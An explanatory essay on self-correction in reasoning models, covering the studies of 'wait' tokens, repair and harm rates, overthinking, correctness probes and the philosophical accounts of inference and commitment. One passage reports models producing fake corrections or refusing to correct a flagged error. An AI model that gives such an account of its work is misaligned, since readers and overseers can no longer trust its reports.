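In the invented trace about Nadia's rolls, the model multiplies 4 by 12, gets 46, writes "Wait, let me check the multiplication" and arrives at 48. This is self-correction, meaning that a model repairs its own mistake without outside information about whether its answer is right. A failed code test, a grader's score or a user's complaint is outside information, and it shows the model that there is a mistake to look for. In self-correction, the model has to work that out alone.

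DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an automatic checker during training but not when it answered new questions, so the corrections it made then count as self-correction. According to the summary of earlier research in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), language models often fail to correct their reasoning reliably without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They have more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them.

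### The "aha moment" and the word "wait"

R1-Zero seemed to have overcome this. In a well-known example from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of the model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. The model's use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly during training. Nobody had explicitly taught the model to reflect, so DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives were enough for a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies by itself.

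The example is less impressive than the model's announcement of an "aha moment". The model then squares both sides just as it did before, and the printed excerpt ends before any new idea appears.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models can reflect on their reasoning before any reinforcement learning. The study gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It already produced a fair number of reflections, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that one reason traces grow is that DeepSeek's training method favours long wrong answers over short ones. The method divides each attempt's effect by its length, so each token of a wrong 2,000-token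 answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 200-token answer.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that did not habitually write "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because its base model handled the prompt format badly. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it.

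In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the word became common during mid-training, when the data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to 13 uses per 1,000 tokens. So reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit the model already has, but models can improve greatly without it. Those models may still re-check their work without saying so.

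### Repairs and harm

Whether reflection raises accuracy depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs (the repair rate), and $h$ the share of right answers that it makes wrong (the harm rate). Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then repairs 20% of its wrong answers (its repair rate) and spoils 5% of its right ones (its harm rate). It repairs four answers and spoils four, so its accuracy stays at 80%, although anyone reading the four repairs would see it correcting itself. To improve, a model that starts at 80% needs a repair rate more than four times its harm rate, and one that starts at 95% needs a rate more than 19 times as high. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy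 in this way, and *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to check their own answers, defines the same two rates.

If the rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches $r/(r+h)$. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for a single question, assuming the model gets only its latest answer in each round. In the example the limit is 0.2/0.25, or 80%, so a model that starts there gains nothing. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after the first round and about 69% after the second, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after the first round.

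A corrected answer doesn't show that the model noticed a mistake. If the model simply answers every question again with the same chance of success as before, it will fix some answers and get others wrong that it had right, and its average accuracy will stay the same.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, tested five models without extended thinking. Self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342, a net loss of 2.1%. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found fault with a correct solution. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, possibly because the models started with more right answers on the easy questions.

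### A million traces from small models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for aha moments on a much larger scale. They used DeepSeek's algorithm to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They collected over a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real revision of the earlier idea. About 6.3% of traces did, and these were usually less accurate.

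The overall comparison exaggerates the difference in accuracy between attempts with and without a shift in approach. The smallest model's accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, but more than four fifths of its shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When the comparison controlled for the problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower with a shift. Even that gap doesn't show that shifts reduce accuracy, because a model is more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly.

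The researchers then queried the models again with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The cue appeared whether or not the first answer was right, so it gave no information about correctness. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points across all traces, although the paper's introduction links this gain to high uncertainty. The gains were larger where the model was most uncertain, meaning that it spread its probabilities over many possible next tokens.

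The paired results also give the repair and harm rates for mathematics:

| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it changed wrong answers to right ones. Its accuracy rose only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose almost 14 percentage points. Only the 7-billion-parameter model seems able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to a useful degree.

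d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that spontaneous shifts are symptoms of unstable inference, not a mechanism for self-correction. That may well be true of these models, but they are poor examples of reasoning models, since the training raised their accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points. The paper reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1, but R1 solved only about 53% of MATH-500 in this set-up. Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% for a smaller model distilled from it. Something in the set-up probably held R1 back, so the result says little about how it normally works.

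### Self-correction after a mistake

A study from August 2026 found more benefit. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label the behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some models worked with text and others with text and images. For each behaviour $b$, they calculated its lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

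Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the other models' responses. Reasoning models also tested more hypotheses and expressed more uncertainty. But these were not the behaviours that went with the largest differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Lift, text | Lift, text and images |
|---|---|---|
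| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | −16.1 |

The top row is suspect because GPT-4o had the right answer when it labelled the traces. In the text models, traces labelled as having fitting confidence were correct 99.6% of the time, so the label may partly reflect that the answer was right.

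The evidence on self-correction is stronger. Among traces with at least one failure, such as an invalid inference, those that included self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. With thinking enabled, attempts that included self-correction were right 27 points more often than other attempts at the same problem. Without it, the difference was only 8 points.

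D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found the opposite, and different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. They asked GPT-4o to be conservative and ignore small edits, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revision of an earlier step or claim. Changing Nadia's 46 to 48 clearly counts under the second definition, but perhaps not under the first. Qwen3-4B had also received far more reasoning training. Plausibly, well-trained models benefit from repairing particular steps, while weak models mostly change their approach when they are already failing to solve the problem.

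The benefit also depends on the task and the size of the model. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a failure, compared with 17.8% for the other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension, they did worse than the other models, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. In a family of models that work with images, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. Perhaps it made fewer mistakes that were worth correcting but still tended to correct itself.

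Both studies rely on labels from a language model. Kou and colleagues found that such labels can show the opposite trends in revision from human labels. Nyandwi and colleagues did check 120 text traces by hand, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions about six main behaviours.

### Thinking past the best answer

Overthinking means continuing to reason when it no longer helps or even does harm. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured it in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each reasoning trace off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. They found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 points below its peak.

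The two figures don't rise and fall together:

| Test | Tokens after the peak | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61.4% | 16.98 |

On MATH-500, most of the extra thinking was wasted but did little harm. The losses measured on the other tests are probably overstated, because the method compares the end of a trace with the best of many noisy measurements. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at every point in a trace, further thinking would neither help nor harm. But with 16 answers at each of the roughly 33 cut-off points in a typical trace, the best point would score around 75% by luck, and the method would report a loss of 25 points. This effect is largest where the model is unsure, which may help explain the large loss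 on GPQA.

The step-by-step results are more convincing. Early in a trace, accuracy rose from one point to the next more often than it fell. Later, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and falls made up a larger share of the changes that did occur. The repair and harm formula implies roughly this pattern, because as a trace goes on, there are fewer wrong answers left to repair and more right ones that could be spoiled.

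These findings don't give the model an easy rule for when to stop. The best stopping point varied widely even between the same model's traces for the same question, and Guan and colleagues could find it only by comparing the answers with the solution.

### What the network registers about its own answers

A model might stop reasoning at a better time if it could detect when its answer was correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network contains this information. They used QwQ-32B and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with up to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace wherever the model began a new line of reasoning, and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer the model had just reached was correct.

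Their usual measure was the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Most probes exceeded 70%, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model exceeded 90% on the AIME. The signal was weaker in logic puzzles, where the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 67%. The probes could often predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. A probe on a similar Llama model without reasoning training did much worse, which suggests this training strengthens the signal.

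The models don't fully use the information that the probe detects. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. The probes compared answers to different questions, so they may partly have detected which questions were easy, and stopping early on easy questions would also save tokens. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would separate correctness from difficulty. The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but not reliably between mathematics and logic.

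There is similar evidence from larger models. According to Kou and colleagues, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS and found that turning points in a trace tend to occur where probes detect a shift in the model's expected answer. So a "wait" at least sometimes accompanies a real change inside the network.

### People thinking aloud

The finding that models reflect less than people comes from a study that has since changed considerably. In November 2025, The Decoder reported on its first version, which compared 171,485 model traces with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People evaluated their progress more and switched more flexibly between ways of representing a problem. In one checkerboard puzzle, a person gave a short argument based on the colour pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates and jumped between hypotheses for more than 7,000 tokens before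 reaching a similar abstraction.

The current version of the paper, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, has 1,346 human recordings and compares people and models on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 scored each trace from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning. After an adjustment for length, models scored higher on 25 of them, including some on which the first version had favoured people:

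| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a step | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Going back to an earlier step | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Reformulating the problem | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge and limits | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Taking account of the situation and other people | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The claim that models change their representations less often than people do has therefore not held up. The comparison may even be unfair to people, who tend not to say familiar steps aloud, as Li and colleagues point out.

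Models and people still differ in when they reflect. On problems with no clear method or checkable answer, models checked their steps and progress much less than on ordinary word problems, whereas people did so about equally on both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from training that rewards verifiable answers, so they check mainly where they can recompute something. The models' wrong attempts also gave a reader less warning, because they were almost as coherent as the right ones. People's wrong attempts were much less coherent than their right ones, and people sometimes said that they were bad at this type of problem.

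### When "wait" responds to a mistake

The best way to distinguish a check from the sound of one is to plant a mistake. Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. If $H$ is how often it appeared after an error and $F$ how often it appeared without one, the model's sensitivity is

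$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A model that writes "wait" just as often in both cases has a sensitivity of zero, however reflective it sounds. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 more sensitive, but also readier to write such words when nothing was wrong. To take invented figures, if $H$ rises from 30% to 60% and $F$ from 10% to 25%, sensitivity rises from 0.76 to 0.93, although false alarms have more than doubled.

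The model then has to find the error and fix it. In a small test reported in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looked for one planted error in chains of arithmetic and equations. It often identified the exact step but sometimes chose a later one. In *FoE* (2026), researchers told reasoning models that their work contained an error. In their first solutions, the models corrected the error 67.1% of the time and only appeared to correct it 32.4% of the time. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct dominated. The models would presumably correct fewer errors if they weren't told about them.

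Reflection therefore works best early, while the answer is still in doubt, and on problems where the model can redo a step and compare the results. The model also needs enough training to fix more errors than it introduces. After a complete solution to an easy problem, more reflection is mostly repetition, and there is little evidence that it helps on problems with nothing to recompute. The model can write "wait" in any of these cases, so the word alone doesn't show whether reflection is helping. In Nadia's problem, an experimenter could test whether the model is checking its work by replacing the 46 with 48 before it continues. If the model still writes that the multiplication was wrong, it is only reproducing the wording of a correction.

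## Inference as taking premises to support a conclusion

Replacing the 46 with 48 would show whether the mistake causes the model to write "wait", but not whether the model infers anything, because one state can cause another without inference. Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that the shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helps cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer one from the other.

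A direct connection between two thoughts isn't enough for inference either. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't inferring the second thought from the first. But someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet is making an inference. Philosophers disagree about what this person does that the depressive doesn't.

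### The taking condition

The logician Gottlob Frege held that to infer is to make a judgement because one recognises that other truths justify it. Boghossian loosens this slightly, since people also infer from false premises and infer badly. His version, which he calls the taking condition, requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. The depressive doesn't meet this condition, because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering.

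The idea behind this condition is that reasoning is something people do to work out what their beliefs support. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the condition by comparing two kinds of mistake. Misreading a face is something like suffering an optical illusion, whereas we can fairly call someone hasty or biased for making a bad inference. Boghossian adds that the condition explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without the proof, an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

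Applied to reasoning models, the condition gives a short argument:

1. To infer, one must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason.
2. A reasoning model only produces likely continuations of a text, and takes nothing to support anything.
3. Therefore a reasoning model does not infer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The second premise is a contested empirical claim. "Produces likely continuations" describes the network's output but leaves open how the network determines which continuations are likely. It might do so partly by registering that 48 and 30 support 18.

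Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, made an earlier argument of this type in 2007. He claimed that robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. Reasoning models constantly write such questions, and the answers sometimes change what they write next. Denying that writing a question amounts to asking it would require a separate argument.

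Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, instead excludes machines on the grounds that people don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At best, people hold those who design, build or use the machines responsible. This reason would exclude a model whatever happened inside it, so it isn't evidence for the second premise.

### What the Tortoise wouldn't grant

The best-known difficulty for the first premise is older than the condition itself. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, had the Tortoise accept two statements from a proof in Euclid:

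- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.

The Tortoise won't accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write C down, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on:

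$$C_{n+1}: \quad (A \land B \land C_1 \land \dots \land C_n) \rightarrow Z$$

Months later they have reached a thousand and one steps. Nobody replied to Carroll's note in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), but it is now a classic. The usual moral is that the step from premises to conclusion can't just be another premise, and that at some point the thinker has to take that step.

This threatens the taking condition if taking is a kind of belief. The belief that A and B support Z looks like Achilles' C, so the thinker would also have to take A, B and C together to support Z. Boghossian separates two problems. First, if a thinker has to infer that the premises support the conclusion, that inference requires its own taking. Second, once the thinker has the taking, using it to reach the conclusion seems to require another inference.

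Boghossian answers the first problem by saying that in basic cases it simply strikes the thinker that the conclusion follows, and this intuition doesn't itself require an inference. For the second, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and who acts on this general intention without stopping to infer anything. Smithies replies in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the player does infer, only too fast to notice, by combining the intention with the belief that the ball is coming to the left. Smithies doesn't claim to have shown that Boghossian's answer is impossible, but without a better example it is hard to see how an intuition guides a thinker to a conclusion.

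The story of the Tortoise gives us reason not to look for inference in the wording of a language model's trace. A model could write "these facts imply the answer" after every line, but each remark would only add another premise to Achilles' list. If a model does infer, the move from 48 and 30 to 18 has to happen in the network's computation, just as a person has to make that move without writing down a rule for it.

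### Toddlers, dogs and chimpanzees

Smithies also objects that the condition is too strict. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" A dog hears it and fetches a ball. Both seem to know who is there, and inference seems to be the only way they could, yet neither has the concept of one thing supporting another. Adults also infer without reflection. Someone might go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride.

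Boghossian replies that takings can be tacit. People first learn the rules for operating a phone explicitly, for example, and later follow them without thinking. He guesses that children acquire a basic notion of support at around three or four. His reply covers the sleeper and most children, but not the toddler or the dog. He accepts that animals don't infer in the sense he cares about.

Another objection from Smithies is more damaging because it concerns the contrast used to introduce the condition. Suppose the depressive takes his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that taking it this way triggers the conclusion by mere association. He would then meet the condition without inferring anything. Boghossian concedes that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", but he has no account of what that way is. So even if the condition is necessary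 for inference, it doesn't explain what separates inference from mere causation.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that weaker requirements explain the same facts. They distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion, which means representing them as support, from treating them as support, which means using them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it. A toddler can treat premises as support without representing them that way. McHugh and Way also discuss an oddity that Hlobil raised against earlier accounts in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be very strange to infer from a promising horoscope that one will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. They argue that a rule against rejecting the support one relies on is enough to explain the strangeness, without requiring a separate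 thought that affirms the support.

Wright (2012) also concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, would rather keep a version that animals can meet, because without one, inference might become something that merely happens to a reasoner. In the experiments Melis discusses, an ape sees that food is going into one of two cups, but not which one, and then sees that one cup is empty. In one study, chimpanzees chose the other cup in 95% of trials. They responded to evidence, whether or not this is strict deduction. Melis suggests that a feeling of rightness about the step, which needs no concept of support, could serve as taking.

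Melis also requires that a reasoner who comes to reject a premise give up the conclusion, unless there is another reason to believe it. Melis motivates this with an example in which Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The news is a good reason for the conclusion because the two teams played each other that day, but Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that almost any news would have led to the same conclusion. Researchers can test whether a language model meets the requirement without first deciding whether it has feelings or concepts.

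### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum go further and describe inference without mentioning support. On their account, the simplest inferences are transitions between thoughts that have parts arranged as in a sentence. A rule built into the thinker's mental architecture applies to that arrangement, whatever the thoughts are about. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow goes on to think that Bertha is a cow, and would go from "red bicycle" to "bicycle" in the same way. The mind doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

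They distinguish inference from association by what can change each. A man who learns that bananas are really red, and that he has been the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. A mere association between the two ideas would fade only after he had repeatedly encountered one without the other. They also cite an experiment in which people read "if p then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. When people saw q instead, p became no easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. Simple deductions can apparently happen without awareness, and so without a conscious judgement that the premises support the conclusion.

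Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wrote about human minds, and their account does not quickly settle whether language models infer. QwQ did much worse at block-stacking when the actions had misleading names, which one would not expect if it were following a rule that ignores content. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system can have a rule and still fail to apply it because something interferes. Cheng and Zhang's latent models come closer to fitting the account. They learned to follow chains of statements such as "A is B" whatever the names were, though nobody has shown that their activations have parts arranged like a sentence.

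### Four cases

If somebody types 4 × 12 − 30 into a pocket calculator, it shows 18. The calculator would trivially pass Melis's test, since a different entry gives a different result. Yet hardly anyone would say that it inferred how many rolls Nadia has left. The taking condition correctly implies that it didn't, and for a good reason, which is that the person who decided to subtract the 30 from the 48 did whatever taking there was.

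Now suppose a customer guesses 18 and, when asked why, works out a justification. The customer then sincerely takes the numbers to support the answer, but didn't get the answer from them. The guess therefore fails the second half of the condition, that one must draw the conclusion because of the support. However, Boghossian counts changing one's basis for a belief as a kind of inference. If the customer would now give up 18 on finding a mistake in the working, the guess has become a reasoned belief.

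In the third case, a model writes "therefore, 18" at the end of a trace although its answer settled much earlier, as often happens. Boghossian treats "therefore" as a sign that a person takes the premises to support the conclusion, while McHugh and Way think it may mark only that the person is making an inference. When this model writes "therefore", the word is evidence of neither. The condition correctly implies that the closing lines didn't produce the answer, but it can't show whether the model had already inferred it, as a mathematician has when writing up a finished proof.

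In the fourth case, the model's answer changes to 48 when the premise about selling 30 rolls is removed. This rules out a model like Sam, but it doesn't show whether the model meets the taking condition, because the calculator's answer would change too, and so might a thought that depended on mere association. The condition requires the network to represent the sale as a reason for subtracting, and no behavioural test can show that directly.

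A better test would keep the premise but change the problem so that the premise no longer supports the conclusion. The problem could still say that Nadia sells 30 rolls, but add that they came from yesterday's batch and ask how many of today's are left. A model that treats the sale as a reason to subtract only when it is one should answer 48. The irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic work similarly, and models that subtracted the five small kiwis failed. Consistent success on varied problems of this kind would be good evidence that a model treats premises as support in McHugh and Way's sense. The argument's second premise would then be true only if "takes" means something stronger, and McHugh and Way's objections, along with Smithies', are reasons to doubt that inference requires that.

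### Widening the word or giving it up

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, don't require a reasoner to take its premises to support its conclusion. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, test the lines of thought they produce and try again. Kempt and Lavie consider this a form of reasoning, but a brittle one because the models lack common sense and contact with the world. They compare it to children learning to reason by copying others, and to adults using a rule of thumb without knowing why it works.

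The comparison is fair, and a useful reminder that little everyday reasoning starts from first principles. But the definition relies on the phrase "intellectual capacity" to exclude the calculator, and Kempt and Lavie don't explain it. They also mention that replacing written steps with meaningless filler tokens sometimes gives the same result. In those cases, the model can't have solved the problem by imitating a person thinking aloud, so their account fits only traces whose content helps produce the answer.

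Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, wants to drop the word "reasoning" and speak of "inference" in the statistician's sense, which means generalising from a sample and is roughly what machine learning calls prediction. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, $\kappa$, a function that assigns to each text $x$ a probability for every possible next token. What people call reasoning is then a matter of how stable these probabilities are. If $t$ rewords a text without changing its logic, a stable model satisfies

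$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. $V$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If a model answers 18 with probability 0.9 when Nadia bakes rolls and 0.7 when she makes candles, and otherwise answers 13, the difference is 0.2. A second measure requires that when a text $x$ leads to a conclusion $y$ by a logical rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. That can't be right as it stands. If the same premises lead to two different conclusions by the rule, the model can't give each of them a probability above one half.

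Højer argues that training doesn't enforce such stability, so a model's apparent logic only reflects regularities in its data. The measure of stability is useful, but the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Any computer with finite memory can also be described as a Markov process, even one running a program that checks proofs, so that description can't show that a system doesn't follow logical rules. Højer also writes as if models were trained only to predict text, but reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers.

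People's answers also depend on the subject matter. In a well-known task that Melis describes, people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about vowels and even numbers, but correctly when it is about sealed letters and stamps, although the logic is the same. If reasoning required answers that never vary in this way, most people who took the test would not count as reasoning either.

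## Commitment and being bound by what one has said

People who turn over the wrong cards in that task have made a mistake, and whoever points it out can expect them to admit it. Some philosophers think that being answerable in this way is what makes someone a reasoner. On this view, an accountant who signs the accounts is a reasoner and the spreadsheet that produced the figures is not, because only the accountant can owe other people a defence or a retraction.

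The idea goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In 1956 he argued that when we say people know something, we are placing them in "the logical space of reasons", where they can justify what they say, rather than describing a state inside them. He thought much the same about meaning. *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes his remark that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but it wouldn't know that a red thing can't also be white all over.

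Robert Brandom developed this into a full theory of language in the 1990s. On this theory, a speaker who asserts something commits to it and to whatever follows from it. The speaker may or may not also have an entitlement to the claim, that is, an adequate reason for it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that Brandom treats conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which people keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

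### How one claim changes the score

Suppose that Ana holds up a tie in a shop and tells Ben, "This is red." Ben's score for her might develop like this:

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says, "This is red." | The tie is red, so it isn't white | Yes, because she is looking at it |
| Ben points out that the lamp above her is red | The same | Not until she answers |
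| By the window, Ana says, "It's white," but doesn't take back "red" | The tie is red, and the tie is white | No, to neither |
| Ana says, "The lamp misled me. It isn't red." | The tie is white, so it isn't red | Yes |

Ana keeps both commitments when she contradicts herself. Ben can hold either against her, but she is entitled to neither until she gives one up. Other people's scores change too. Before he noticed the lamp, Ben could have concluded that the tie would match his red scarf, and could have referred anyone who doubted the colour to Ana. Once she withdraws her claim, he loses his reason for that conclusion.

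A commitment can also be stronger than the entitlement behind it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this to text from language models. If a model overstates the evidence for an effect, a reader may think the effect is large and the matter settled. The error then spreads to the reader's further conclusions, for which nobody will ever hold the model to account. It is also easy to test whether a speaker accepts the consequences of a claim. For example, anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) bases a measure of consistency on such obligations.

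### The argument against language models

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article that turns Brandom's theory against language models. According to the article, models don't understand language, because they take no part in the practice that Brandom describes. Extended from understanding to reasoning, the argument is:

1. To reason, one must undertake commitments and be answerable for them.
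2. Only someone who follows norms can do this, and a regularity in behaviour is not obedience to a norm.
3. Language models have only regularities.
4. Therefore a model's deliberation binds it to nothing, and is not reasoning.

Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the point about regularity with a pupil who has to continue a series of numbers. Suppose that the pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8. Both of these formulas give exactly those numbers when $n$ runs from 1 to 4:

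$$a_n = 2n, \qquad b_n = 2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

The next number is 10 by the formula for $a_n$ and 34 by the formula for $b_n$. A longer list of even numbers would rule out $b_n$, but another formula could always fit the longer list and then differ from $a_n$. So if the pupil writes 34, the pattern alone can't show that this is a mistake, because we could equally say that the pupil was following the formula for $b_n$ all along.

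Brandom rejects both "regularism", his name for theories that reduce following a rule to behaving regularly, and the theory that following a rule means consulting a statement of it. People can consult a statement correctly or incorrectly, so they would need another rule for consulting it, then another for that one, much as Achilles needed ever more premises. On his own account, norms exist because people treat one another's behaviour as right or wrong, which they do long before anyone writes the norms down.

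Sambrotta compares language models with children to argue that models have only regularities. When a child calls a green block red and an adult says no, the adult treats the child as having made a claim and having to correct it. Sambrotta describes a language model as learning which words typically follow which others. Training on human feedback adds some correction, but Sambrotta thinks it still only adjusts statistical patterns.

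Other critics make a more basic objection, that models don't care whether they are right. The philosopher John Haugeland called this kind of caring "giving a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, who built on Haugeland's work, distinguishes reckoning, which computers do well, from judgement, which requires a commitment to being right about the world.

### What it takes to answer for a claim

Caring whether one is right sounds like a feeling, but Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, breaks it down into capacities. To be answerable for a claim, a subject must be able to do six things, which Rousse's example of a food truck helps to illustrate:

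1. Guide itself by the rules of a practice, such as ordering food from a truck.
2. Turn its experiences into a commitment about what is so. It sees the window close and judges that the truck is closed.
3. Keep this commitment over time, as part of a continuing standpoint.
4. Notice when the commitment conflicts with its other commitments or with new evidence, such as the window opening again.
5. Revise the commitment when it proves mistaken, and be motivated to do so.
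6. Explain all this to other people when they ask.

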